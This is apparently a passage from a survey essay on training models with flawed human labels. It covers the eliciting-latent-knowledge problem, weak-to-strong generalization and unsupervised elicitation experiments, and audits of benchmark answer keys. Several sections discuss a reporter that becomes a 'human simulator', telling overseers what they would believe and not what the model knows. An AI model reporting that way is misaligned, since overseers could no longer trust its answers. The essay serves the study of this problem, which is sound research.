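Demski's remedy is to treat the teacher's labels as weaker evidence. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities, takes each observation as certain and discards every possibility inconsistent with it, which is a mistake if some of the labels are wrong. A softened update might only double the odds of what a label indicates. A claim with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) would then have odds of 1 to 2 (33%).

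Softening alone only delays imitation, since ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024. So Demski also limits the labels' total influence by making each additional label count for much less. For example, one label might multiply the odds by 2, the next by the square root of 2, the next by the fourth root of 2, and so on. No number of labels could then multiply the odds by more than 4.

In the mole example, a developer might let all the labels together count for no more than 200 ordinary ones. Predicting the annotators' mistakes would then be worth at most 94 bits, which is too little to justify adding the 112-bit clause "benign if pale". But the correct labels would count for less too, and they would still have to distinguish malignancy from every other concept the model might learn. To set the limit, the developer has to decide how far to trust the annotators, which can't be determined from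 the labels alone.

Demski admits that the formal details are rushed, including how to measure a label's influence. Demski also does not expect the proposal to offer more hope of superhuman performance, or of good answers in situations unlike those in training.

### Is there only one honest translation?

Aiming for a direct translator assumes that there is a right way to translate a model's calculations into human terms. Critics object that many translations would make the labels true. Suppose a search matches the words "diamond" and "vault" to patterns of numbers inside a network, keeping any match that makes people's answers correct. It may match "diamond" to the network's representation of eggs. The larger the network is relative to the number of labels, the more mistranslations like this are likely to fit. The search could even start from the answer a person would give and then construct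 an interpretation of the numbers that makes it true. The resulting reporter would effectively be a human simulator, even though each of its answers would be true under some interpretation.

The objection resembles Kripke's problem with "plus" and "quus", and more labels of the same kind won't fully remove it. Christiano and colleagues concede that they can't precisely define the translation they want or explain why one should exist. Their intuition is that people's picture of the world and the predictor's picture both predict well because both correspond to reality. A good translation would go from the predictor's picture to reality and then to the human picture. A translation that confused diamonds with eggs would go wrong in at least one of those steps, even if it matched every label so far.

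Several translations may be acceptable even if the human simulator is not. If a technician with permission went into a data centre last night, "nobody entered" may be a reasonable answer to a question about burglars and a false answer to a question about dust. But if a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake, every reasonable translation of "Is the diamond still there?" gives the answer no. Christiano and colleagues set borderline cases aside, so they need translations to agree only in clear cases like this one. If the model can predict that the fake will look real on camera and can predict how people use the word "diamond", it has the information it needs to answer correctly.

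Another reply is to use evidence other than labels about the vault. Researchers could examine parts of the network, work out what each part represents, and train the reporter on their findings. They could also trace how a representation developed during training. The reporter would then have to fit the network's structure as well as the labels. But the researchers' interpretations are also human labels, and a reporter could learn to predict the systematic errors in them too.

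Translating and simulating differ less for response-dependent concepts such as rudeness, because an accurate translator also has to predict human reactions. But the translator has to predict the reactions of well-informed readers, whereas a simulator trained on labels may learn those of hurried annotators who saw one line of the exchange.

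## What do strong models do when trained on labels from a weaker source?

In theory, a strong student can either correct its teacher's mistakes or copy them. Most experiments that test which happens follow the design of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper that shares its title with Demski's later essay. The researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They had no such models to test, so they used small language models to supervise larger ones.

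They first trained a small model on labels they treated as correct, and had it label new examples. Then they trained a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on the correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

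where each term is an accuracy on test examples and the ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 15/30 = 50%. As the research group EleutherAI points out, a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The researchers tried three kinds of task:

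| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Source of the "correct" answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language datasets | Over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | Published answer keys |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero to over 40% | The best move in each position |
| Predicting preferences between chatbot answers | Usually about 10% | The choices of OpenAI's labellers |

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every setting. Performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with student size on the language datasets but fell in chess, where it was close to zero for the largest students trained by the smallest supervisors. Training a chain of models, each supervising a somewhat larger one, improved the chess results but barely helped with language and did not help with preferences.

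The three sets of answers that the researchers call "ground truth" depend on people to different degrees. A chess position has a best move regardless of what anyone thinks. The language datasets include science questions, which have factual answers, and a dataset that asks whether someone's excuse is valid. On the excuse questions, a higher score shows better judgment only if the people who made the answer key were right.

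Large language models have also read a great deal of human text, probably including questions like those in the tests, which could make good answers unusually easy to bring out. To reduce this problem, Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with image models that had learned from unlabeled pictures, using an older image classifier, AlexNet, as the supervisor. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the better student scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels, and the same student scored 74.9% when trained on correct labels, for a PGR of 41.5%. Weak labels can therefore bring out abilities that a model did not get by reading people's answers.

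### Why were human preferences the hardest to recover?

The third task was to train a reward model, which predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Developers use its predictions to train the chatbot, so this task is the closest of the three to teaching a model human values. It also had the worst results, with a PGR that almost never exceeded 20%. Burns and colleagues list the reason for these poor results as an open question.

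Some of their experiments suggest part of an answer. They gave the student extra training in predicting the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also stopped training at the point where the student's accuracy was highest, PGR reached about 30–40%, similar to the other tasks. The student may at first have had no ready concept of a good chatbot answer for the weak labels to bring out. But finding the best point to stop requires the correct labels, so a developer who needs weak supervision couldn't use that second step.

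The human labels used to score the student may also have lowered the PGR. Suppose the supervisor matches the labellers' choices 62% of the time, the ceiling is 72%, and 4 of the 10 points between them come from labeller habits unrelated to helpfulness, such as preferring longer answers. A student that learned everything about helpfulness but none of these habits would score 68%, for a PGR of only 60%. Burns and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it is unlikely to account for the full shortfall, since habits alone would have to make up 90% of the gap to produce a PGR of 10%.

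The student's score in this example is fair if the company wanted a model of its labellers' preferences, including their habits. If it wanted a model of helpfulness, the student deserves a higher score, because the ceiling partly measures how well a model can learn the labellers' quirks.

### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues changed what the student was trying to match. In their "confidence loss", the target for each example is a mixture:

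target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 30%. With α at 0.75, the highest value used, and the student's answer rounded up to 100%, the target is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 100 = 82.5%, so the student keeps its answer. α rose gradually over the first fifth of training so that the student could learn what the task was before relying on its own answers.

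On the language datasets, this method raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. The researchers had balanced the datasets so that half of the correct answers were "yes", and the method relied on this to set its rounding threshold. A developer with unlabelled photographs of moles would not know what proportion are malignant, and would have to estimate it from the weak labels.

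The confidence loss makes the student more confident in its existing predictions, whether or not they are correct. It works when the student makes fewer mistakes than the supervisor. It failed in one experiment in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), where GPT-2 supervised a much larger model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Ordinary training had a PGR of 3.9%, while the confidence loss had a PGR of −10.8%, which means the student did worse than its supervisor.

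One proposed method trains the student on its own answers only where it probably knows the answer, and on adjusted weak labels elsewhere. The student learns to estimate this probability for each question. For example, it estimated 99.6% when the proposed answer was that cancer results when the cell cycle is no longer regulated, and 13.4% when the proposed answer was that pollutants dissolving in rain form "acid snow".

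| Training method | Science questions | BoolQ | Everyday stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 46.0% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| Confidence loss | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% |
| Selective | 64.8% | 14.9% | 35.2% |

The figures are PGRs with GPT-2 as the supervisor. The selective method did best on all three datasets, but most of the gap on BoolQ remained. The method also needs correct answers, because the student learns to tell when it is right by comparing its answers with the answer keys of other datasets. Lang, Huang and Li show that this skill carries over from science questions to reading and mathematics, all of which have answer keys. Teaching a model in the same way to tell when it is right about rudeness would first require a trusted answer key for rudeness.

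### What if the mistakes are easy to predict?

A large model may find a small model's mistakes harder to imitate than people's mistakes, because it has read about people's habits. Burns and colleagues call this a major difference between their experiment and the problem they care about. In an appendix, they describe tests in which they made the supervisor's mistakes easier to predict.

In one test on science questions, the supervisor and student were simple classifiers that used features of a language model's internal activity. The student had all of the supervisor's features and more, so it could reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly. It improved very little on the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student scored much higher than its labels. When the labels contained both kinds of mistake, the student scored about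 as well as the supervisor would have without the random mistakes, because it removed those but kept the systematic ones.

Another test introduced mistakes into the correct labels of several language datasets, keeping the error rate the same but changing where the mistakes fell. PGR varied enormously. When all the mistakes were on the longest questions, the student learned them much faster than it learned a small model's mistakes.

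The most extreme test added a sentence to each question, giving the supervisor's answer and asking the student what it thought. The student could then predict the label just by repeating that answer. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

The last test exaggerates the problem, since the annotator's verdict doesn't normally appear beside the mole. But it shows that the good results in the main experiment depended on how hard the mistakes were to predict, as well as on the strength of the student. The experiment can't determine where human annotators' mistakes fall between these extremes, because no person supplied the weak labels.

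### Copied mistakes and shared mistakes

Readers argued over these results beneath *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an invented dialogue about AI alignment. The dispute began with Yudkowsky's claim that human errors are regular enough for a model to learn them. One commenter replied that stronger students in the OpenAI experiment kept improving with the same teacher, so the problem was not obviously fatal. A second commenter used the paper's plots to estimate where a student's mistakes came from:

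| Supervisor's answer | Share of questions | Student agrees | Student is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% |

The student is wrong on 34% of questions, and on 28% it gives the same wrong answer as its supervisor. The second commenter concluded that copying was already the main obstacle to better performance.

The arithmetic is correct for yes-or-no questions, where a student that agrees with a wrong answer must be wrong. The inputs are rough, since the commenter read them off plots and chose 70% as a middle value in a range that depends heavily on the student's size. The first commenter replied that this dependence was what mattered, because larger students agree with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues reported this and found it surprising. But the problem can still be large when agreement falls. If agreement on mistakes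 dropped from 70% to 50% and nothing else changed, the student would be wrong on 26% of questions, and 20 of those 26 percentage points would be mistakes it shared with its supervisor.

A third commenter objected that the student can make the same mistake as its supervisor without copying it. Some questions are hard for both models, and the student would get them wrong even after training on correct labels. The plot of agreement doesn't show how a student trained on correct labels would do, so the 28 points are a mixture of copying and ordinary failure. The objection is right, and it is especially clear when supervisor and student are the same size, because two similar models trained separately on correct labels would also make many of the same mistakes.

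Other figures in the paper limit how much of the 28 points this could explain. In one comparison across several language datasets, models trained on correct labels averaged 82%. If the student in the estimate could also reach 82% with correct labels, it would still miss 18% of all questions. Even if all of those misses were among the 28 points, the weak labels would account for the other 10. If it could reach 90%, they would account for at least 18. These amounts don't measure copying alone, because a student trained on poor labels may also learn the task less well.

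The change in accuracy during training is better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every label once. On the language datasets, stopping when accuracy peaked gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end. The student could answer some questions correctly before it fitted the labels more closely and got them wrong. With the confidence loss, students agreed with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes and became more accurate, which also suggests that copying had been lowering their accuracy.

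Copying the weaker source's mistakes hurt students' performance in these experiments, and larger students copied less. The forum's optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about which of these facts would matter for future models. Burns and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble fitting another model's mistakes when they have limited data. If that is why larger students copied less, the trend may not continue for a model that is very good at predicting people. Another commenter expected that carefully choosing when to stop training would usually keep performance from falling as students got stronger, but that performance might level off. The commenter allowed that it could still fall if stronger models improved faster at learning the mistakes than at learning the task.

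### When most of the labels are right

The first commenter also cited 2017 experiments in which Rolnick and colleagues trained image classifiers on very noisy labels. The classifiers stayed accurate even when the wrong labels favoured a class easily confused with the right one. The second commenter pointed out that the correct label was always at least as common as any wrong one. When the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%.

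If 20% of the pictures of a handwritten 1 are labeled "7", a classifier that learns these proportions perfectly will give "1" a probability of 80% and "7" a probability of 20%. Its top answer is still "1", so it scores as if it had learned nothing from the wrong labels. If 60% were labeled "7", its top answer would be "7" for every handwritten 1. On this account, the classifier looks robust because scoring counts only its top answer.

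Someone replied that, if the second commenter were right, accuracy should have stayed flat until the wrong label became as common as the right one. It fell earlier, so the experiments don't fit the simplest version of that explanation. One suggestion was that noise also makes learning harder when data are limited. The experiments also don't test the worry about annotators very well, because the 1s labeled "7" were chosen at random. When annotators call every pale melanoma benign, the mistake is predictable and the wrong label is the most common one for those photographs.

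### Talking like a pirate

Other researchers have tried to use weak labels only to indicate what the task is, and rely on the strong model for everything else. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) wanted to teach GPT-3.5 to answer questions like a pirate, using the weaker Falcon 7B as the teacher. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in pirate language but wrongly named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

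Ordinary training on Falcon's answers taught GPT-3.5 the pirate accent but also made it less capable. For example, the original model could list words that rhyme with "instruct", but the trained one greeted the user in a pirate accent and gave no rhymes.

Somerstep and colleagues analyse a simplified version of the problem, in which training pulls the strong model towards the weak labels while a second force, of strength η, holds it near its original behaviour. If *w* is the weak teacher's systematic error and *s* is how far the original strong model is from the desired behaviour, the expected squared error is at least

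*w*² / (1 + η)² + η²*s*² / (1 + η)².

When η is zero, the student inherits all of the teacher's error, and when η is very large, it hardly learns the new behaviour. At η = 1, a quarter of each squared error remains, and no value of η removes both errors.

Their alternative is to show the original strong model a few of the weak answers as examples, have it answer the remaining questions, and use those new answers as the training labels. GPT-3.5 inferred from the examples that it should talk like a pirate, and its answer named Paul Newman. The proof that this works assumes that the strong model can already produce the desired behaviour, so the examples only need to identify it.

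In this case, the accent and the facts are easy to separate, and anyone can look up the cast of a film. The labels defined the style the researchers wanted, but they were only evidence, and poor evidence, of who played Billy the Kid. A label of "rude" is harder to separate in this way, because a few examples may not show whether annotators who call a blunt regional greeting rude have misunderstood the dialect.

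### Asking what the model knows about Alice and Bob

A model that repeats its annotators' mistakes may still represent the right answer internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a question contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes, based on simple rules, when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. He called a review positive if it contained any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

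The researchers then used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They trained the probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's, scoring each by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, where 50% is chance. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth. When the probes were trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, the best kind recovered 75% of the gap. Its average score was 79%, against a floor of 53% and a ceiling of 87%.

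Probes worked best on the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes tracked what Bob would say. These results are encouraging for attempts to build a direct translator, because they show that training a model to give wrong answers doesn't necessarily erase the right ones.

But the researchers had chosen both sets of labels, and each model had learned the correct answers from Alice's questions. A model trained only on annotators' labels has no correct answers to show where the annotators are wrong. Mallen and colleagues suggest starting with cases that people can judge confidently, such as short pieces of code that are clearly secure or clearly vulnerable. For a concept like rudeness, the annotators who supply the confident cases might all make the same mistakes.

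### Labels without a labeller

If weak labels carry mistakes, one solution is to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label their own training data. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels *D* with a high score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to the labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labeled "true". The number α sets the balance between the two. Without I(D), the model could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

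The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, chooses the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score goes up. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on, which helps it escape a poor start. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

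| Task | Trained on supplied labels | Trained on its own labels | Source of the answer key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | Published solutions, with an AI model checking the steps |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | The benchmark's key |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 68.0% | Majority vote of four people |
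| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | Bloggers' own statements |

In most rows the supplied labels came from the same source as the key. In the third row they came from single annotators, and the model did better with its own labels. The key in that row is the majority vote of four people, so the result shows only that the model predicted this majority better than a model trained on individual votes did. A model that averages out individual mistakes would have this advantage even if it understood helpfulness no better than the voters.

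The last row is more informative about people's limits. Each question paired a blog post by a man with one by a woman, and the model had to pick the man's. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the answer key didn't depend on how the annotators or the model read the posts. Five annotators labelled 100 of the test pairs and were right on 60%. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be ten points higher or lower, but even 70% is well short of 80%. The model used cues in the posts that people missed, and the bloggers' stated genders confirmed that it was right. Wen and colleagues chose the task for this reason, not to build a better gender detector.

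The researchers also used the method to train a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained one assistant with a reward model based on the model's own labels, and another with a reward model based on professional human labels. The two scored about the same on average. The assistant trained with the model's own labels did better on conversation and safety, and the other did better on mathematics and code. But the scores came from a third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they were not an independent measure of which assistant was more helpful. The result shows that the method is practical for a commercial chatbot, but it is weaker evidence that the model's labels were right.

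The method fails when the model cannot infer the intended concept. Wen and colleagues imagined people who prefer poems that mention the sun. They built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, then asked a model to label the better poem without telling it about the preference. The method did no better than chance. Insight into poetry could not help, because the preference defined which poem was "better". A community's conventions about rudeness fall between this example and arithmetic. A model will have learned many of them from its training data, but it can't infer which community the developer has in mind unless somebody specifies it.

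### Why coherent labels are often right

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why labels that fit together can work as well as correct ones. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers. A more likely set of answers takes fewer bits to describe, so preferring coherent labels means preferring simple explanations, and the model's earlier training determines what counts as simple. The paper argues that a pretrained language model is the best available guide to simplicity because it has learned from the largest available sample of data.

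The theory also suggests that the method may fail on mistakes that many people make in the same way. Such mistakes are common in human text, so they may be as simple for the model to describe as the truth, and labels based on them could be very coherent. Wen and colleagues found that a model's own labels were more useful to it than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. They suspect this is because the model's labels agree better with its own understanding of the task. If that understanding is slightly wrong, the mistakes will be systematic, and looking for more coherence will not expose them.

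### Politics instead of truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of this kind on harder data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used several unsupervised probes and a method similar to Wen and colleagues' that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples guided by its previous labels. They also trained probes on easy questions with known answers.

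The researchers first tested the methods by adding a pattern that might stand out more than the truth. Each maths problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, and they stated that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution instead usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The character's opinion probably lowered accuracy more because a language model has learned to track what people believe.

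Another test used public statements that had two sets of labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. Every method mostly succeeded when instructed to label political leaning, but when instructed to label accuracy, all but one type of method still produced labels that matched political leaning better. A developer who looked only at how well the labels fitted together would have had no reason to suspect that the model was sorting statements by political leaning.

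Models also had trouble recognising malicious computer commands after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. None of the methods that learned from these examples ranked malicious commands below safe ones more than 75% of the time. A probe trained on a separate set of easy labelled questions reached 87% with a larger model, but only 67% with a smaller one. Clinics would face a similar imbalance, since most moles are harmless.

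The third challenge mixed maths problems with political claims about what society ought to do. Canavan and colleagues wanted methods to give confident verdicts on the maths and intermediate scores to the political claims, which they treated as claims the model could not settle. All the methods were about as confident about politics as about maths. The researchers concede that the mixture is artificial and that some methods simply learned to tell the two datasets apart. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's confidence as a sign that a question has a definite answer.

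Combining several probes, or mixing unsupervised training with a few easy labelled examples, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues could measure all these failures because they had kept the correct answers. They warn that a developer might want to use such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. There would then be no correct answers to check against, and the method could keep failing unnoticed until something went badly wrong.

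## When a model and an answer key disagree, which is wrong?

Suppose annotators answer a yes-or-no question wrongly on a share *e* of examples, and a model answers it wrongly on a share *m*. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so that wrong labels are no more common where the model is wrong than where it is right. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The label alone is wrong on e(1 − m) of the examples and the model alone on m(1 − e), so the label is at fault in this share of the disagreements:

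e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + m(1 − e)].

If 5% of the labels are wrong, 1,000 examples give these numbers:

| Model's error rate | Disagreements | Label wrong | Model wrong | Share with the label at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 230 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 10% | 140 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 5% | 95 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 59 | 49.5 | 9.5 | 84% |

As a model improves, it makes far fewer errors but still disagrees with about as many wrong labels. With the same labels, a developer who always blames the model will usually be right when it errs 10% of the time and usually wrong when it errs 1% of the time. A more careful answer key only delays this change until the model improves further. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the model errs on 0.2% of examples, the label is at fault in 83% of disagreements.

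In practice, model errors and label errors are often correlated, because a model trained on the annotators' labels learns some of their mistakes. Suppose the model copies 30 of the 50 wrong labels in every 1,000 and errs on 1% of the correctly labelled examples. Only 20 label errors now appear as disagreements, while the other 30 are counted as correct answers. The share of disagreements in which the label is wrong falls from 84% to 68%.

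The formula needs two error rates that nobody knows in advance, so someone has to look at the disputed examples. A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the model or the answer key is wrong. In *Theia*, Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) had AI models caption 100,000 disaster photographs. Another model, which saw only the captions, judged whether they mentioned what the human labels listed. The captions covered only 46% of the labels. They suggest that the comparison exposes inconsistent labelling, but a caption that omits a flood may just be a poor caption. In one of their examples, the smaller captioning model mistook a crashed aircraft for a boat.

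### Looking again at disputed labels

The best-known early audit is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021). They used models to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and paid people to check them. The checkers found that about half of the flagged labels they reviewed were wrong, which implied an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rate was at least 6%. In 2020, Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's test photographs and allowed several labels for each, since many show more than one object. Some model answers previously counted as errors turned out to be correct because the photograph had more than one correct label.

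In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) applied language models to four datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, and the text to check reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The label was "inconsistent", but the models gave a 98% probability that the text was consistent.

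The researchers took 160 examples from each dataset and averaged the predictions of four models, each with four differently worded prompts. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed examples in random order without seeing either answer. They agreed on 75.7% of the examples they both judged, and on 93.2% after discussing their differences. The first two columns come from the study, and the other two are calculated from those.

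| Dataset | Disagreements | Label wrong | Model wrong | Share with the label at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 22.5% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 13.2% | 62% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 16.3% | 28% |

The models were more accurate than the labels only on dialogue, but their confidence helped predict which side was wrong. When it exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were errors. Nahum and colleagues also reversed the labels that differed from the language models' confident answers, then trained smaller models on the changed data. This worked better than leaving the labels alone, as one would expect when most of the reversed labels were wrong.

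Correcting the test labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa, an older and smaller model that the researchers had trained on the original kind of label, fell from second place to eighth of nine on their main measure. It may have learned some of the annotators' habits and lost credit for them once the key changed.

However, Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models' averaged prediction agreed with it, so their corrections could turn the models' apparent errors into correct answers but never the reverse. The models' measured accuracy was therefore bound to rise, and only the size of the increase was informative.

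### Exams made of questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert-level questions designed so that leading AI models would fail it. Selecting questions this way also favours those with wrong answers in the key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers in the key, and models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The models will fail 190 sound questions and will appear to fail nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. If the organisers keep only the questions that models appear to fail, about 21% of the exam will have a wrong answer in the key. If the models can solve 95% of the sound questions, the figure rises to 51%.

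Careful checking could remove these questions, but the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each one, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse used one of these systems and independent experts to examine 321 chemistry and biology questions. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's makers later did their own check and put the error rate at 18%.

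In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entire exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided because settling them would require rarer expertise or contested assumptions. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or its answer had been faulty. Some of the 1,143 repairs were to ambiguous questions rather than wrong answers.

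Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark, despite expert authorship and peer review. Earlier estimates were only 7% to 10%, according to Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

### Twelve model errors in 250

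The most detailed recent audit concerns physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 502 questions from four benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The benchmarks' own scoring rejected its answers to 250. Physics PhD students then reviewed those 250 and assigned each a single cause:

| Cause | Questions | Share |
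| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty question or reference answer | 143 | 57.2% |
| Correct answer rejected by the scoring method | 95 | 38.0% |
| Model error | 12 | 4.8% |

In the middle row, the model and the key agreed. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key had (√6/18)P, which are equal, but the scoring program compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit. One has to check that a label and a model really disagree before asking which is wrong.

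The top row includes plain mistakes. For a question about the angles between stars, the key gave −√2, although the correct algebra in its own solution led to 2 − √2. The row also includes questions without a definite answer. One asked how long an electron took to reach a detector and offered three possible times, but gave neither the electron's speed nor the distance. The key gave 33 nanoseconds, while the model answered that the time could not be determined.

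GPT-5.6-Sol may have given more than 12 bad answers, because the reviewers blamed the benchmark whenever the question or its key was defective, even if the model's answer was also poor. Two reviewers examined 196 of the questions and disagreed about the cause for 56. In 34 of those cases both cleared the model, but in the other 22 one reviewer blamed it and the other did not. A third review settled each dispute. Because the final count of model errors was so small, different decisions on those 22 could have changed it considerably.

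GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the researchers excluded 86 of 202 questions. All 86 came from the 98 questions on which the model had failed every attempt in an earlier run. The researchers didn't review the questions it had passed, so the procedure couldn't have lowered its score. They point out that the model often had correct solutions to the excluded questions, which suggests that the original score was too low but doesn't show by how much.

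### Experts as auditors

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) propose a repeated audit called audit-then-score. An AI agent checks the claims in a dataset, and where it disagrees with the current label, it must submit evidence and an explanation. An auditor compares these with the reasons recorded for the label, and changes the label if the agent has the better case. The researchers score the agent only after this audit. The next agent starts from the revised labels and can challenge them too.

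The researchers tested the procedure on research reports written by AI systems. PhD students checked whether the scientific literature supported claims in their own specialties. Among these claims, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, most of which they had made by inserting an error into a genuine sentence. Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then audited three increasingly capable agents, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

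Because the answers were known, Huang and colleagues could see whether the experts weighed the evidence or just deferred to the agent. In the first round of auditing, the hidden claims divided as follows:

| Before the audit | Share of claims | Correct after the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Expert wrong, agent right | 28.0% | 22.4% |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 16.1% | 13.3% |
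| Both wrong | 11.2% | 0% |

The experts accepted 80% of the agent's correct challenges and 17% of its mistaken ones. If they had deferred to the agent every time, they would have been right on about 73% of the claims, so their own judgment added something. But they corrected none of the claims that both had got wrong, because nobody had challenged those labels.

The experts' original labels were wrong in 63% of the disagreements. The formula gives the same figure from the two error rates, 39.2% for the experts and 27.3% for the agent. Treating the errors as independent was therefore a good approximation here, perhaps because errors planted by researchers are not especially likely to fool people and agents in the same places. The approximation would be less accurate for annotators' own systematic errors.

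The starting accuracy of 60.8% is weak evidence of how accurate experts are in general. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so someone who called every claim unsupported would have been right on 84% of them. The students mostly erred by missing subtle insertions in long technical reports. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the agent's evidence from the effect of rechecking. Asking some experts to recheck the same claims without help could test this.

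The first labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time. As disputes became rarer, the number of claims needing their attention in the main test set fell from 621 to 361, then 247, then 182. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could gradually fit the labels to the agents' style of reasoning. They plan to have experts re-examine the dataset whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

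### Checking an answer and producing one

The auditors in these studies had an easier task than the original annotators because they were judging answers someone had already found. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (Ding, Botzer and Weninger, 2021) studied this difference using entity linking, in which a person or model marks names in a text and links each to its Wikipedia article. Normally a model gets credit only if it marks exactly the same words as the annotator and chooses the same article. If the annotator marked "President Obama" and the model marks "Obama", the model's answer counts as wrong.

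Ding and colleagues instead showed people individual links and asked them to accept, change or remove each one. The links came from two models and from the answer keys of eight datasets, and all were judged the same way. By this measure, both models' links were almost always acceptable, though the models had scored poorly under exact matching. People usually accepted the models' links at least as often as those in the keys. Depending on the dataset, 10% to 70% of the links people accepted were missing from the key.

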